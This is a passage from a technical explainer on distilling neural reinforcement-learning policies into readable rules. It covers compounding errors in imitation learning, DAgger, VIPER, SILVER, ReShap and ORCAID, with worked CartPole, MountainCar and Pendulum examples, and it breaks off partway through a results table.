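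Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* for systems that look easy to control. Their main theorem assumes that the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both when the system runs alone and when the teacher controls it. The teacher is smooth and deterministic. The learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes, doesn't know the equations of motion, and can't consult the teacher or the system again. Its student must be "simple", meaning a smooth function of the current state, with any added randomness the same in every state.

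Under these conditions, there are problems where a learner can make the error on the teacher's states small, but any simple student's closed-loop error is at least proportional to that small error times 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 17,000 over 200 steps, though the growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how steep and curved the student may be. The result holds for every learning method that returns a simple student, including methods that use recorded rewards.

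A one-variable example from the paper shows the mechanism. The state x follows

next x = ξ·ρ·x + u

where u is the action, ρ is a known number above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The teacher knows ξ and holds x at zero, so its record contains no information about the sign. Near zero, any smooth student that leaves x = 0 alone behaves like u = k·x. Each step therefore multiplies an error by k + ρ if ξ is +1, or by k − ρ if it is −1, and no k makes both smaller than 1 in size.

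With ρ = 1.1, k = −1.1 and an initial error of 0.001, the error vanishes in one step if ξ is +1, but if ξ is −1 it grows 2.2-fold per step and passes 1 after nine steps. With k = 0, the error takes 73 steps to pass 1 for either value of ξ. This system is unstable without control, but for the main theorem, Simchowitz and colleagues build a pair of two-variable systems that each settle without control. The recorded episodes stay on one line and look identical for both systems, but any linear student that matches the teacher along that line makes one of the two unstable.

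In an experiment with this construction, the cloned network's error on held-out teacher data fell during training while its closed-loop error rose. Random actions did better in closed loop than any of the learned policies, because the system settles unless something consistently pushes it the wrong way.

If the system may be unstable without control, the growth factor rises to 2 per step for every kind of student. But that theorem applies only to systems with many state variables, at least 48 for 200 steps. All of these are worst-case results about specially built systems, and they don't imply that an ordinary task will behave this way.

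The learner can still avoid this problem in several ways. If it knows the equations of motion, it can consider only students that keep the system stable. A student with memory can work out ξ from the effect of its first action. In the experiments, committing to four or eight actions at a time ("action chunking") removed the exponential growth. Randomness that varies with the state also helps, as does a non-smooth student.

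Most of these are unattractive for readable rules. A linear leaf model is a smooth, memoryless student, so the theorem covers it. A threshold rule with a jump is not smooth, but that alone doesn't make it safe. The non-smooth policy that Simchowitz and colleagues use to escape the bound reverses its response on ever narrower bands around zero, which no rule with only a few boundaries can do.

Spreading out the data is the more useful remedy. If the recorded states at every step after the first have a smooth, broad distribution and the teacher stabilises the system, plain behaviour cloning with a smooth student avoids exponential growth. The loss is at most the training error times a factor proportional to H, plus a small term for states near the edge of the data. DAgger is also an option when the teacher is a saved network and the system is a simulator, because the theorem's ban on further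 queries no longer applies.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some are harmless and others end the episode. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use information that many trained teachers already contain. Let V(s) be the return the teacher expects from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the return if action a comes first and the teacher takes over afterwards. The loss of a student in state s, and the weight their algorithm gives the state, are:

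```
loss(s)   = V(s) − Q(s, student's action in s)
weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)
```

The loss is the return given up by departing from the teacher once. Its sum over the states the student visits exactly equals the difference in return between teacher and student, provided the values used are those for the steps remaining. This loss is awkward to minimise directly, so the algorithm assumes that any wrong action is the worst one available and uses weight(s) as its loss. With two actions, the assumption always holds because the only wrong action is also the worst one.

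Their algorithm, VIPER, fits a decision tree as follows:

```
pool = empty
for i = 1 to N:
    run M episodes with the teacher (i = 1) or the latest tree (i > 1)
    add every visited state and the teacher's action there to the pool
    draw a training set from the pool, picking each pair with
        probability proportional to weight(s)
    fit a new tree to the training set
return the tree that does best in cross-validation
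```

Apart from the weighted sampling, this procedure is DAgger. Suppose the teacher's expected return is 300 in each of two states, and the worst action reduces it to 297 in the first and to 10 in the second. The weights are 3 and 290, so VIPER samples the second state about 97 times as often.

Weighting replaces the factor u in the bound, which treats every mistake as the worst one, with the average reward lost per mistake. For ε = 0.01 and T = 200, the student makes 2 mistakes on average. If nine in ten mistakes lose 1 unit of reward and the tenth loses 100, uTε is 200, whereas the weighted bound is 21.8. Both figures leave out a smaller term that depends on the number of rounds. The guarantee strictly applies only to a version of the algorithm with a convex loss, and Bastani and colleagues describe the tree version as a heuristic.

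They also construct a case where counting disagreements picks the wrong student. A corridor has a large prize that the teacher reaches by walking left and then turning down, and a slightly smaller prize at the right-hand end. The only possible students are "always left" and "always right". Counting disagreements selects "always left", which differs from the teacher only at the turn but gets no reward, over "always right", which differs almost everywhere but collects nearly the full reward.

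On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as state variables, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that won every point. The smallest DAgger tree to do so had 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20 out of 21, the VIPER tree had 127 nodes and the DAgger tree had 3,459. The run took 80 rounds of ten episodes.

The weights are only as accurate as the teacher's estimates of Q, and some teachers don't estimate Q. PPO, for instance, trains a network that gives each action a probability. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability in place of Q. Two actions with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 differ by 4.6 on this scale, and two with 0.6 and 0.4 differ by 0.4. This difference measures the teacher's confidence, which can be high even in states where the choice of action matters little.

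VIPER's weighting also affects where a linear threshold rule places its boundary. A DQN teacher picks the action with the highest Q value, so it switches between two actions where their Q values are equal. VIPER's weight is therefore zero on the teacher's boundary and small near it. The student gets the states right where a wrong action would lose the most reward, but its boundary may be some distance from the teacher's. If the aim is to describe the teacher, this is a reason to prefer unweighted data or even to fit only on boundary points.

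### Using the costs without further queries

DAgger and VIPER both need a teacher that can answer questions during training. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* adapts the idea of costs to one fixed set of recorded episodes. Its student has one linear score per action, which a standard formula (softmax) turns into probabilities. The method, called EXPLAIN, adjusts the weights to make the following as large as possible:

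average of A(s, a) − η · sum of (student's probability − teacher's probability)²

Here A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of an action over the teacher's usual behaviour. The average is over recorded states, with actions drawn from the student. A(s, a) is the negative of VIPER's loss, so the first part penalises mistakes more when they lose more value. The second part is plain imitation and treats all actions alike, and η sets the balance between the two parts.

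The objective comes from a lower bound on the student's return relative to the teacher's, but the bound is of little use for choosing η. Its coefficient on the imitation part is γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 495,000 for γ = 0.99. The pendulum experiments used η = 0.01.

Those experiments tested when the advantage part helps. The Inverted Pendulum task, balancing a pole on a cart, had 100 numbered actions with values spread from 0 to 4π, and the force was three times the sine of the chosen value. Most forces could therefore be produced by about four different actions. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes from a DQN teacher, imitation alone came close to the teacher and improved with more episodes. Adding the advantage gave a higher average return and less variation across six training runs.

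On a Mountain Car task with 50 levels of force, imitation alone was sufficient. According to the paper, small errors have limited effects there but compound quickly on the pendulum. In the terms of Ross and colleagues, u is small because a car that pushes the wrong way for one step loses a little speed and can regain it. The pendulum task also has duplicate actions, which are different numbers that produce the same force. Imitation penalises choosing a duplicate of the correct action, while the advantage treats the two as equal. The experiments don't separate this effect from compounding errors.

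The same method gave a very short rule for a share-trading teacher. Nearly all the useful weight was on two variables, the amounts that buyers and sellers were offering at the best current prices. The rule is to buy if the buyers' amount is larger and to sell short if the sellers' amount is larger. This is a linear threshold rule with weights of 1 and −1, and it is profitable only if trades cost nothing.

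### Practical choices

The number of episodes matters more than the number of steps, because consecutive states are nearly identical. Ross and colleagues' finite-data guarantee includes an uncertainty of √(2·ln(1/δ)/n) in the error rate, where n is the total number of episodes and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For δ = 0.05, VIPER's 800 Pong episodes leave an uncertainty of 0.087, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 60,000 episodes. Published student policies have been fitted on far fewer, from three episodes to several hundred, so a sensible procedure is to add rounds of data collection until the closed-loop return on fresh episodes stops improving.

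Whether to thin out over-visited states depends on which states dominate the data. In early rounds on Super Mario Bros., much of the data showed Mario stuck in one place. Letting the teacher choose some of the actions, with a probability that halved each round, freed him and raised the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030, a gain of under 2%. ORCAID handles imbalance by clustering and resampling.

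*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* went further and kept only states in which some power line carried more than 85% of its rated load. The resulting tree agreed with the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, yet it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the teacher. According to the study, a different cut-off could change the result. A fidelity score measured on filtered data also applies only to the states that were kept.

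Noise should be added to the action that drives the system, but the recorded action should be the one the teacher would have chosen. Reversing a single push in CartPole changes the cart's next velocity by about 0.39 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.59, far outside the ±0.05 range of the starting states, and the teacher's next actions then show how to recover. Noise in the recorded actions doesn't have this benefit. The power-grid study stored three randomly drawn teacher actions for each state, which gave some states contradictory labels. The study suggests this is probably why a random forest of 100 trees matched the teacher less often than the single tree did. Adding the same amount of noise to the finished student's actions doesn't help either, because the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues covers such students.

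If the teacher is a saved network, it can also label states that no policy has visited. For MountainCar, a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities takes only 10,000 queries. Some of those states are impossible, such as moving right at full speed at the left-hand wall, and the teacher's labels for them are not based on training. The same caution applies to DAgger when an early student reaches states that the teacher never learned to handle.

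If only a log is available, for example from a human operator or a sealed commercial controller, collecting more of the same data may add little, as the driving experiment showed. EXPLAIN can use the log if it includes Q values for every action, or if someone can estimate them from the recorded rewards. Otherwise, the data support the rule only within the range of states the log covers. The power-grid study recommends handing control to a conservative fallback outside the familiar range, and an engineer can roughly check for this with a few more threshold tests.

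## Fitting a single boundary between two actions

An engineer who has a list of states and the teacher's action in each can fit a boundary with methods much older than reinforcement learning. The usual choice is *logistic regression*, which turns the weighted sum for each state into a probability that the teacher pushes left:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The fitting program adjusts w and b to make the teacher's recorded actions as probable as possible. P(left) is above one half exactly when the sum is positive, so the fitted student is a linear threshold rule.

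### From fitted coefficients to a rule

Fitting usually works better on standardised variables, but the rule has to accept raw measurements. To convert the result, the engineer divides each weight by its variable's spread and moves the means into the offset. Suppose the positions in a MountainCar log have a mean of −0.4 and a spread of 0.3, and the velocities have a mean of 0.002 and a spread of 0.02. If the fitted sum is 0.1 times the standardised position, minus 4 times the standardised velocity, plus 0.3, then in the original units it is

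0.333p − 200v + 0.833

Dividing by 200 gives 0.0017p − v + 0.0042, which produces the same actions apart from rounding. The division loses only the information about how sharply the action probabilities change near the boundary. In the undivided version, the sum is −1 for a car moving 0.005 faster than the boundary velocity, so the probability of a left push is 27%. If the weights were ten times as large, the probability would be 0.005%.

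If a line separates the teacher's two actions perfectly, larger weights always fit better, so the fit never converges. Most programs prevent this by penalising large weights, which is another reason to standardise the inputs. In raw units, the velocity weight in this example is 600 times the position weight, largely because velocities are small numbers, so the penalty would fall almost entirely on the velocity weight.

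A support vector machine is a common alternative. It chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups of states. When no boundary separates them, it allows some exceptions but penalizes each one.

### Why regression on action numbers is weaker

Ordinary linear regression can also produce a threshold rule. The engineer numbers the actions, say −1 for left and +1 for right, fits a linear formula to the numbers by least squares, and uses its sign. The trouble is the way least squares measures error. Let m be the size of the sum, counted as positive if the sign is correct and negative if it is wrong. The two methods charge the following for each state:

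| m | Least squares, (1 − m)² | Logistic regression, ln(1 + e^−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −3 | 16 | 3.05 |

With targets of +1 and −1, least squares penalizes a state classified correctly by a margin of 5 as much as one misclassified by a margin of 3. States far from the boundary, where the choice of action is obvious, can therefore shift the boundary to the wrong place.

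Suppose a MountainCar teacher pushes in the direction the car is moving, and the log has four states with velocities of −0.002, −0.001, 0.001 and 0.002. Least squares correctly puts the boundary at zero. Adding a fifth state at 0.03, where the teacher also pushes right, moves the boundary to 0.0011, so the student pushes left at 0.001. In logistic regression, the fifth state barely affects the fit once the weights are large enough to separate the other four.

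The switching point also depends on how the actions are numbered. *ReShap* fitted its CartPole rules by linear regression, and the formula for its PPO teacher has an offset of 0.508. If left is 0 and right is 1, and the student rounds to the nearer number, it switches actions when the formula's output crosses 0.5. The equivalent rule that switches at zero has an offset of only 0.008.

### SILVER step by step

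Li and colleagues fitted their boundaries with a longer procedure, which later papers call SILVER. It uses Shapley values to find a few states where the teacher seems close to switching actions, then fits the boundary to those states alone.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the members. In SILVER, the members are the state variables and the earnings are the teacher's action, written as a number. For any set C of variables, let f(C) be the teacher's average action over the states it visits that share the current values of those variables. The Shapley value of variable i is

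φᵢ = sum over all sets C without i of [|C|!·(n − |C| − 1)!/n!] · [f(C and i) − f(C)]

where n is the number of variables and |C| is the number in the set. This is the average change in the expected action when someone learns variable i, over all the orders in which they could learn the variables.

Take again a MountainCar teacher that pushes the way the car is moving and ignores its position. Suppose that its average action is 0 overall, and that at the car's current position it pushes right on 60% of its visits, for an average of 0.2. The car is moving right, so the teacher pushes right (+1). The values are:

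```
position:  ½·(0.2 − 0) + ½·(1 − 1)   = 0.1
velocity:  ½·(1 − 0)   + ½·(1 − 0.2) = 0.9
```

Position gets a tenth of the credit even though the teacher ignores it, because position and velocity are correlated in the states the teacher visits. Li and colleagues took this definition of f from Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), who argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier uses of these values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete. An exact calculation needs f for every subset of the variables, which means 4 subsets for MountainCar, 16 for CartPole and 65,536 for a task with sixteen variables.

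The full procedure is:

```
1. run the teacher (100 episodes in CartPole) and sample states
2. compute the Shapley values of each state, one per variable
3. group these lists of values into one cluster per action
4. find points midway between the centres of two clusters
5. look up the states that those points came from
6. fit a line or hyperplane through those states
```

Step 3 uses k-means, a standard algorithm that places cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance from each list to its nearest centre. Step 5 needs no formula to convert Shapley values back to states, because the program has stored each state with its values. Step 6 is a linear regression that doesn't use action numbers. The weight is −1 on velocity in all three MountainCar rules and on angular velocity in all three CartPole rules, which suggests that Li and colleagues predicted this one variable from the others.

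Step 4 is harder to reconstruct. It calls for the point X that minimises ‖X − μ₁‖² − ‖X − μ₂‖², where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two centres. This expression has no minimum, since it keeps falling as X moves past μ₁ and away from μ₂. Li and colleagues describe a point where the policy is equally likely to choose either action, so they presumably wanted the difference closest to zero. The printed algorithm also keeps only one point for each pair of actions. A task with two actions would have just one, which can't determine the direction of a line, so they must have used more.

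### What the existence proof establishes

Li and colleagues also prove that a unique boundary exists between the Shapley values of different actions. The proof uses the fact that the values in any state add up to the teacher's action minus its average action. If the actions are −1 and +1 and the average is 0, the values add up to −1 when the teacher pushes left and +1 when it pushes right. Each state's list of values therefore lies on one of two parallel planes (lines, for MountainCar), and the plane halfway between them separates the actions.

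The argument assumes a deterministic teacher and a fixed distribution of states. Even then it establishes little, because the total of the Shapley values depends only on the action. SILVER needs a linear boundary between states, and the proof provides one only between Shapley values. For example, if a teacher pushes right at both ends of the track and left in the middle, its Shapley values separate as neatly as any other teacher's, but no single line on a chart of position and velocity separates its actions.

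The claim that the boundary is unique is also too strong, since any parallel plane between the two would separate the actions. Halfway is a reasonable choice, but the paper's formula puts the boundary where the values add up to the average action plus half the gap between the actions. In the example that is 0 + 1 = 1, which is the plane of the right pushes, whereas the halfway plane is at 0.

The same fact about the totals also complicates step 4. With a deterministic teacher, every state that gets a right push is equally far from the halfway plane, however close the teacher is to switching actions. The Shapley values for these states differ only in how they divide credit among the variables, and that division may not show how close the teacher is to switching. The step makes more sense for a teacher that outputs action probabilities, as PPO and A2C teachers do. If the Shapley values explain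 the probability of a push, their total changes gradually and passes through a known value where the two actions are equally likely.

An engineer who can query the teacher can find boundary states without Shapley values. The boundary usually lies between two consecutive states with different actions. The engineer queries the teacher at the midpoint, keeps the half whose endpoints still have different actions, and repeats. In MountainCar, velocity changes by at most 0.0035 per step, so ten queries locate the switching velocity to within about 0.0000034. Step 6 then applies to these states unchanged.

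### The published rules and their results

The three CartPole rules push left when the sum is positive. All three reached the maximum score of 500, but ten episodes is a small test. A rule that failed in a quarter of episodes would still have a 5.6% chance of passing all ten.

The MountainCar rules use the same convention:

| Teacher | Push left if this is positive | Return compared with the teacher's |
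|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.013p − v + 0.0033 | slightly lower |
| PPO | 0.35p − v − 0.3 | higher |
| A2C | 0.003p − v − 0.12 | higher |

These comparisons also come from ten episodes, and the paper plots the returns as bars without giving the numbers. The rules' returns varied less from episode to episode than their teachers' did. According to the project's web page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, variance fell by 23% across the tested environments. The page gives the PPO rule as an example of a policy that people can validate, but the PPO and A2C rules, as printed, push the car right in every state it can reach.

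The paper first appeared at a workshop, and Li and colleagues later published it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. The journal's contents list has a slightly different title (RLJ, 2025). The CartPole coefficients appear to be the same in both versions, since *ReShap* cites the journal version and reprints the workshop's numbers exactly.

### Why a weight doesn't measure importance

The DQN rule for CartPole has about 2.6 times the PPO rule's weight on position, so it is tempting to conclude that the DQN teacher cares much more about where the cart is. But both rules score 500, and the equations of motion show why. Reverse the signs, so that the rule pushes right when

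A·p + B·v + C·θ + ω

is positive. For a nearly upright pole, and with the pushes treated as switching infinitely fast, a small disturbance grows or shrinks in proportion to e^(rt), where r is any solution of

(1.5 − B)·r³ + (1.5C − A)·r² + 14.7B·r + 14.7A = 0

The 1.5 is the ratio between the effects of a push on ω and on v, and the 14.7 is the strength with which gravity tips the pole. If B is between 0 and 1.5, every disturbance dies out exactly when A is above zero and below B·C. All three rules are within that limit:

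| Rule | A (position) | B (velocity) | C (angle) | Upper limit on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.5 | 0.687 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.193 | 0.523 | 1 | 0.52 |
| A2C | 0.4875 | 0.9811 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

In fact, the DQN rule could use the PPO rule's position weight, or the reverse, and still balance the pole under this approximation.

The position weight also affects few decisions. At p = 0.05, the edge of the starting range, position contributes 0.025 to the DQN rule's sum, while a single push changes the sum by about 0.16 through the two velocities. Changing the position weight from 0.5 to 0.193 would shift the sum by 0.015 at that position, so the action would change only in states already very close to the boundary.

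Multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its variable gives a better idea of how much that variable moves the sum. It still doesn't show which variables the teacher uses, because when variables move together, many ways of dividing the weight between them can fit similarly well. Each push in CartPole raises one velocity and lowers the other in a fixed proportion, so a log of balanced runs contains little information about how to divide the weight between them. States from deliberately disturbed runs would help determine the division.

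### When clusters and actions disagree

*ReShap* criticizes SILVER for inferring the actions on each side of the boundary from clusters, because the inferred actions may not match the teacher's. K-means groups states using only their Shapley values, so the teacher may take different actions in states from the same cluster.

Difficult states in CartPole show how this can happen. Suppose the pole leans one way and swings back the other, so that the angle and the angular velocity favour opposite pushes. Four such states might have these Shapley values, leaving out the cart's variables:

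| Pole | Push | Angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| leans right, swings left | right | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| leans right, swings left | left | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| leans left, swings right | right | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| leans left, swings right | left | −1.2 | 0.2 |

Grouping the states by action leaves a total squared distance of 3.92 from the cluster centres, whereas grouping them by the direction of the lean leaves 2.0. K-means minimises this distance, so it groups the states by lean, and each cluster contains one push in each direction. Including easier states, where both variables favour the same push, makes the clusters match the actions more closely. But states where the variables conflict tend to lie near the boundary, so they matter most to the fit.

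*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), first posted in October 2025, extends SILVER by correcting the labels. It keeps the clustering and the lookup, but labels each selected state with the teacher's action in that state. Qian and Zhao argue that cluster distances are a reasonable guide with two actions but not with many, because a state can then be close to several clusters at once.

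Even with corrected labels, the method has too little data. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, and the method keeps one labelled state for each pair of actions, so 1,000 episodes yield only 36 labelled states. Fitting one linear score per action over sixteen variables requires 153 constants in total, far more than 36 states can determine.

*ReShap*, which has the same first author, drops the selection. It runs the teacher for 1,000 episodes and fits the student to every state visited, with the teacher's action as the label. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which variables the teacher responds to. The fit is therefore the plain method from the start of this section, with a choice of student. On CartPole, *ReShap*'s linear regression on all visited states performed comparably to SILVER over 100 episodes for all three types of teacher. That result gives no reason to think the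 Shapley steps improve the boundary.

### Returns by type of student

*ReShap* also compared decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression on three harder tasks: Ms. Pac-Man, another video game called RoadRunner, and LunarLander. The students' returns, as percentages of the teacher's return, were:

| Task | Teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
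| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The table leaves out the A2C teachers for the two video games because they chose the same action in every state, which any student can copy perfectly.

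Linear regression did worst in every row, and its formula for the LunarLander PPO teacher shows how the method can crash the craft. In one of the paper's examples, the craft is falling at 0.17 and the formula gives 2.02, which rounds to action 2, the main engine. If the same craft falls at 0.4, the formula gives 2.64, which rounds to action 3, the right engine. Falling faster switches off the engine that slows the descent, only because the right engine is numbered one higher.

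Numbering the actions causes even more error in RoadRunner, which has 18 of them. If a teacher chooses action 4 half the time and action 12 half the time in similar states, least squares predicts 8, which may be an action the teacher never takes there. CartPole has only two actions, with no other action between them to predict by mistake, which helps explain why linear regression could still balance the pole.

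The comparison between trees and logistic regression is less clear. Trees did better on Ms. Pac-Man, each method did better once on RoadRunner, and logistic regression did better with two of the three LunarLander teachers. The trees also had an advantage in size, because *ReShap* measured returns with the full trees but prints them cut to a depth of three so that people can read them. The LunarLander percentages need some caution too, because a weak teacher's small return makes any difference look large. The DQN teacher there was so weak that a student earned almost twice its return.

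## Fitting several regions with a rule in each

Some tasks can't be solved with a single linear boundary. In Gymnasium's Pendulum task, a motor at the joint of a hanging rod has to swing the rod up and hold it upright, but the motor is too weak to lift the rod in one go. Near the bottom, the controller has to push in the direction the rod is moving to build up speed. Near the top, it has to push against the motion to bring the rod to rest. A linear threshold rule gives the rod's angular velocity the same weight everywhere, so a rule that pushes with the motion at the bottom can't push against it at the top. Using a separate rule in each region allows the velocity weight to have opposite signs in the two places.

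A tree with single-variable tests can create any number of regions, but it has to follow each slanted boundary in steps. According to *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), such trees often become too deep to interpret easily and more prone to overfitting. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, fitted both kinds of tree to the same teachers. They recorded the smallest depth at which a tree's average return over 100 episodes reached a pass mark:

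| Task | Pass mark | Single-variable tree | Oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 475 | 3 | 1 |
| MountainCar | −110 | 3 | 1 |
| Pendulum | −170 | 7 | 5 |
| LunarLander | 200 | more than 10 | 2 |
| CartPole with swing-up | 840 | more than 10 | 7 |

A depth-2 tree for LunarLander has three tests, each with eight weights and a threshold, and four leaves, each with one action, for a total of 31 constants. The oblique tree for the swing-up task has 890 constants, so oblique tests don't guarantee a readable tree.

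Oblique trees can also be the wrong choice. In *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues fitted trees to a MountainCar controller they had written by hand. A single-variable tree matched the controller's return at depth 3, while an oblique tree needed a depth of at least 6. The controller tests one variable at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. Trained networks can have both axis-parallel and slanted boundaries, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows for a PPO teacher in Pong. As a compromise, that paper gives an ordinary tree-fitting program the difference between every two variables as an extra variable. With 17 variables this adds 136 differences, but it only allows slanted tests with weights of 1 and −1.

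### How ORCAID finds its regions

ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, allows weights of any size. It builds an oblique tree, fits a linear formula for each action in every leaf, and then merges leaves that can share a formula.

The program first records runs of the teacher and rescales every continuous variable to between 0 and 1. A teacher spends most of its time in a few parts of the state space, so a fit to the raw record would mainly describe those. To prevent this, the program groups the recorded states into clusters with k-means. It then repeatedly picks a cluster centre at random, adds random noise to each continuous variable and looks up the teacher's action in the resulting state.

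For continuous MountainCar, 1,000 recorded steps are grouped into four clusters, which are then used to generate 1,000 noisy states. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 in rescaled units, or 0.27 in position and 0.021 in velocity if the rescaling covers each variable's full range, so the training states reach well beyond the teacher's path. Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and six actions, uses 6,000 clusters and a noise level of only 0.01. Because the noise is independent in each variable, it can create impossible states. In Pendulum, for example, the state includes the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and adding separate noise to each produces pairs that don't match any angle.

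To split a set of states in two, the program goes through these steps:

```
1. compress the state variables into a few combined variables
   and rescale those to run from 0 to 1
2. pick as many random states as there are combined variables
   and find the hyperplane through them
3. fit a linear formula on each side and calculate the error
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best hyperplane
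5. if its error is above a set limit, improve it by
   differential evolution
6. convert the hyperplane back to the original variables
```

Step 1 uses principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables along which the states vary most. With two combined variables, step 2 might pick the states (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.3). The program solves for the two weights that give a weighted sum of −1 in both states, and gets −0.833 and −1.667. The boundary is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.2. Fixing the sum at −1 rules out the useless solution in which both weights are zero.

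The error in step 3 is

error = (n_L / n)·E_L + (n_R / n)·E_R

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of states on the two sides and n is their total. E_L is the mean squared difference between the teacher's action and the best linear formula for the left side, averaged over the actions if there are several. E_R is the same for the right side. If 600 of 1,000 states are on the left with an error of 0.02, and the other 400 have an error of 0.07, the split scores 0.6·0.02 + 0.4·0.07 = 0.04.

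Each side of a boundary has its own formula, so the best boundary is where the teacher's response changes slope, which need not be where the action changes sign. For example, a teacher that follows the clipped formula for continuous MountainCar with a gain of 100 has a push that is constant at −1, rises along a ramp and is constant again at +1. Two parallel boundaries at the ends of the ramp reproduce it exactly, and the push isn't zero at either one. With a gain of 1,000, the ramp is so narrow that one boundary between two constant pushes is almost as accurate.

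The error jumps when a state crosses a boundary, so the program can't improve the boundary by following the error's gradient. It instead uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate boundaries. The method makes a new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third, and keeps the new one if it lowers the error.

A branch of the tree stops growing when it reaches the maximum depth, when too few states remain, or when one linear formula fits all its states within the error limit. In each finished leaf, the program drops every variable whose coefficient is tiny or whose removal barely raises the error. The rescaling makes the coefficients comparable, because a coefficient of 0.01 on a variable that runs from 0 to 1 can change the action by at most 0.01.

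Next, the program tries one shared formula on each pair of neighbouring regions. It merges them if the shared formula's average error over both is less than twice the limit used for splitting, or if the error in each region rises by less than 5%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list a further condition, but it can hold only when the first one does. Using a stricter limit for splitting than for merging gives the program more regions to combine, but the formula can fit a small region badly while the average stays low. With the MountainCar limit of 0.05, a region of 950 states where the shared formula's error is 0.05 can merge with a region of 50 states where it is 0.9, since the average is 0.0925. With an error of 0.9, the push is typically wrong by almost half its range.

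The last stage is a DAgger loop. The student runs the system, and the program keeps the states where the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions is more than half the width of the action range. For a push between −1 and 1, the two actions have to differ by more than 1, so the program discards states with smaller errors. It clusters the remaining states, adds noise, labels them with the teacher's actions, and fits the student again. The loop stops when no such states remain or when the return falls.

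### Two rules for MountainCar and four for Pendulum

In the worked example of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, a tree of depth 3 for continuous MountainCar shrinks to two rules. One inequality disappears because the leaves on both sides of it merge. Three inequalities remain, and they select between the two MountainCar formulas from the first section. Those formulas take variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling covers the full ranges, they become, in the original units:

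```
any of the three holds:   push = 0.444p + 0.933
none of them holds:       push = 0.333p − 3.571v − 0.75
```

The first formula always gives a force to the right, which grows from 0.4 at the left end of the track to 1 at p = 0.15. The second always gives a force to the left of at least 0.3. The direction therefore depends only on the inequalities, and the formulas set the strength. The size of 16 is the sum of five coefficients in the inequalities, five in the formulas, and six references to inequalities, three in each rule. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, the two rules perform as well as the teacher.

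A depth-2 student for Pendulum shows how regions resolve the conflict between swinging up and balancing. Write c, s and w for the cosine of the rod's angle from upright, the sine of that angle and the angular velocity, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rules, with the signs of the inequalities reversed for easier reading, are:

```
A:  0.24s + 0.97w ≥ 0.60
B:  0.19c + 0.41s + 0.89w ≥ 0.87
C:  0.39s + 0.87w − 0.30c ≥ 0.33

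A and B:           torque = 6.07 − 4.94c − 4.66s
A but not B:       torque = 3.47 − 1.11c − 1.04s − 1.41w
C but not A:       torque = 2.54c − 1.05s − 1.55
neither A nor C:   torque = 2.74c + 3.20s − 2.80
```

The motor limits the torque to between −2 and +2. Suppose again that the rescaling covers the full ranges, −8 to 8 for the angular velocity. When the rod passes the bottom at an angular velocity of +1, only inequalities A and C hold, and the torque is +2. At −1 only C holds, and the torque is −2, so the student pushes with the motion in both cases. When the rod passes the top at +1, all three inequalities hold and the torque is −1.2. At −1 none holds and the torque is +1.54, so the student pushes against the motion at the top. The balance there is rough, because a rod at rest upright gets a torque of 1.1 instead of zero. Students of this depth averaged 88% of the teacher's performance.

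### Results on nine tasks

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks. For each task they trained three teachers from different random seeds with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and fitted three students to each teacher. Every result is therefore an average over nine students, each of which ran for 1,000 episodes. They compared ORCAID with single-variable trees, with Cubist, and with RuleFit, which turns conditions from trees into yes-or-no variables and adds them to one linear formula for the whole state space. All the methods used the same sampling settings and a DAgger loop. The table gives the students' returns as percentages of the teachers', with the size of the student in brackets:

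| Task | ORCAID | Single-variable tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (continuous) | 98 (24) | 99 (185) | 97 (49) | 82 (61) |
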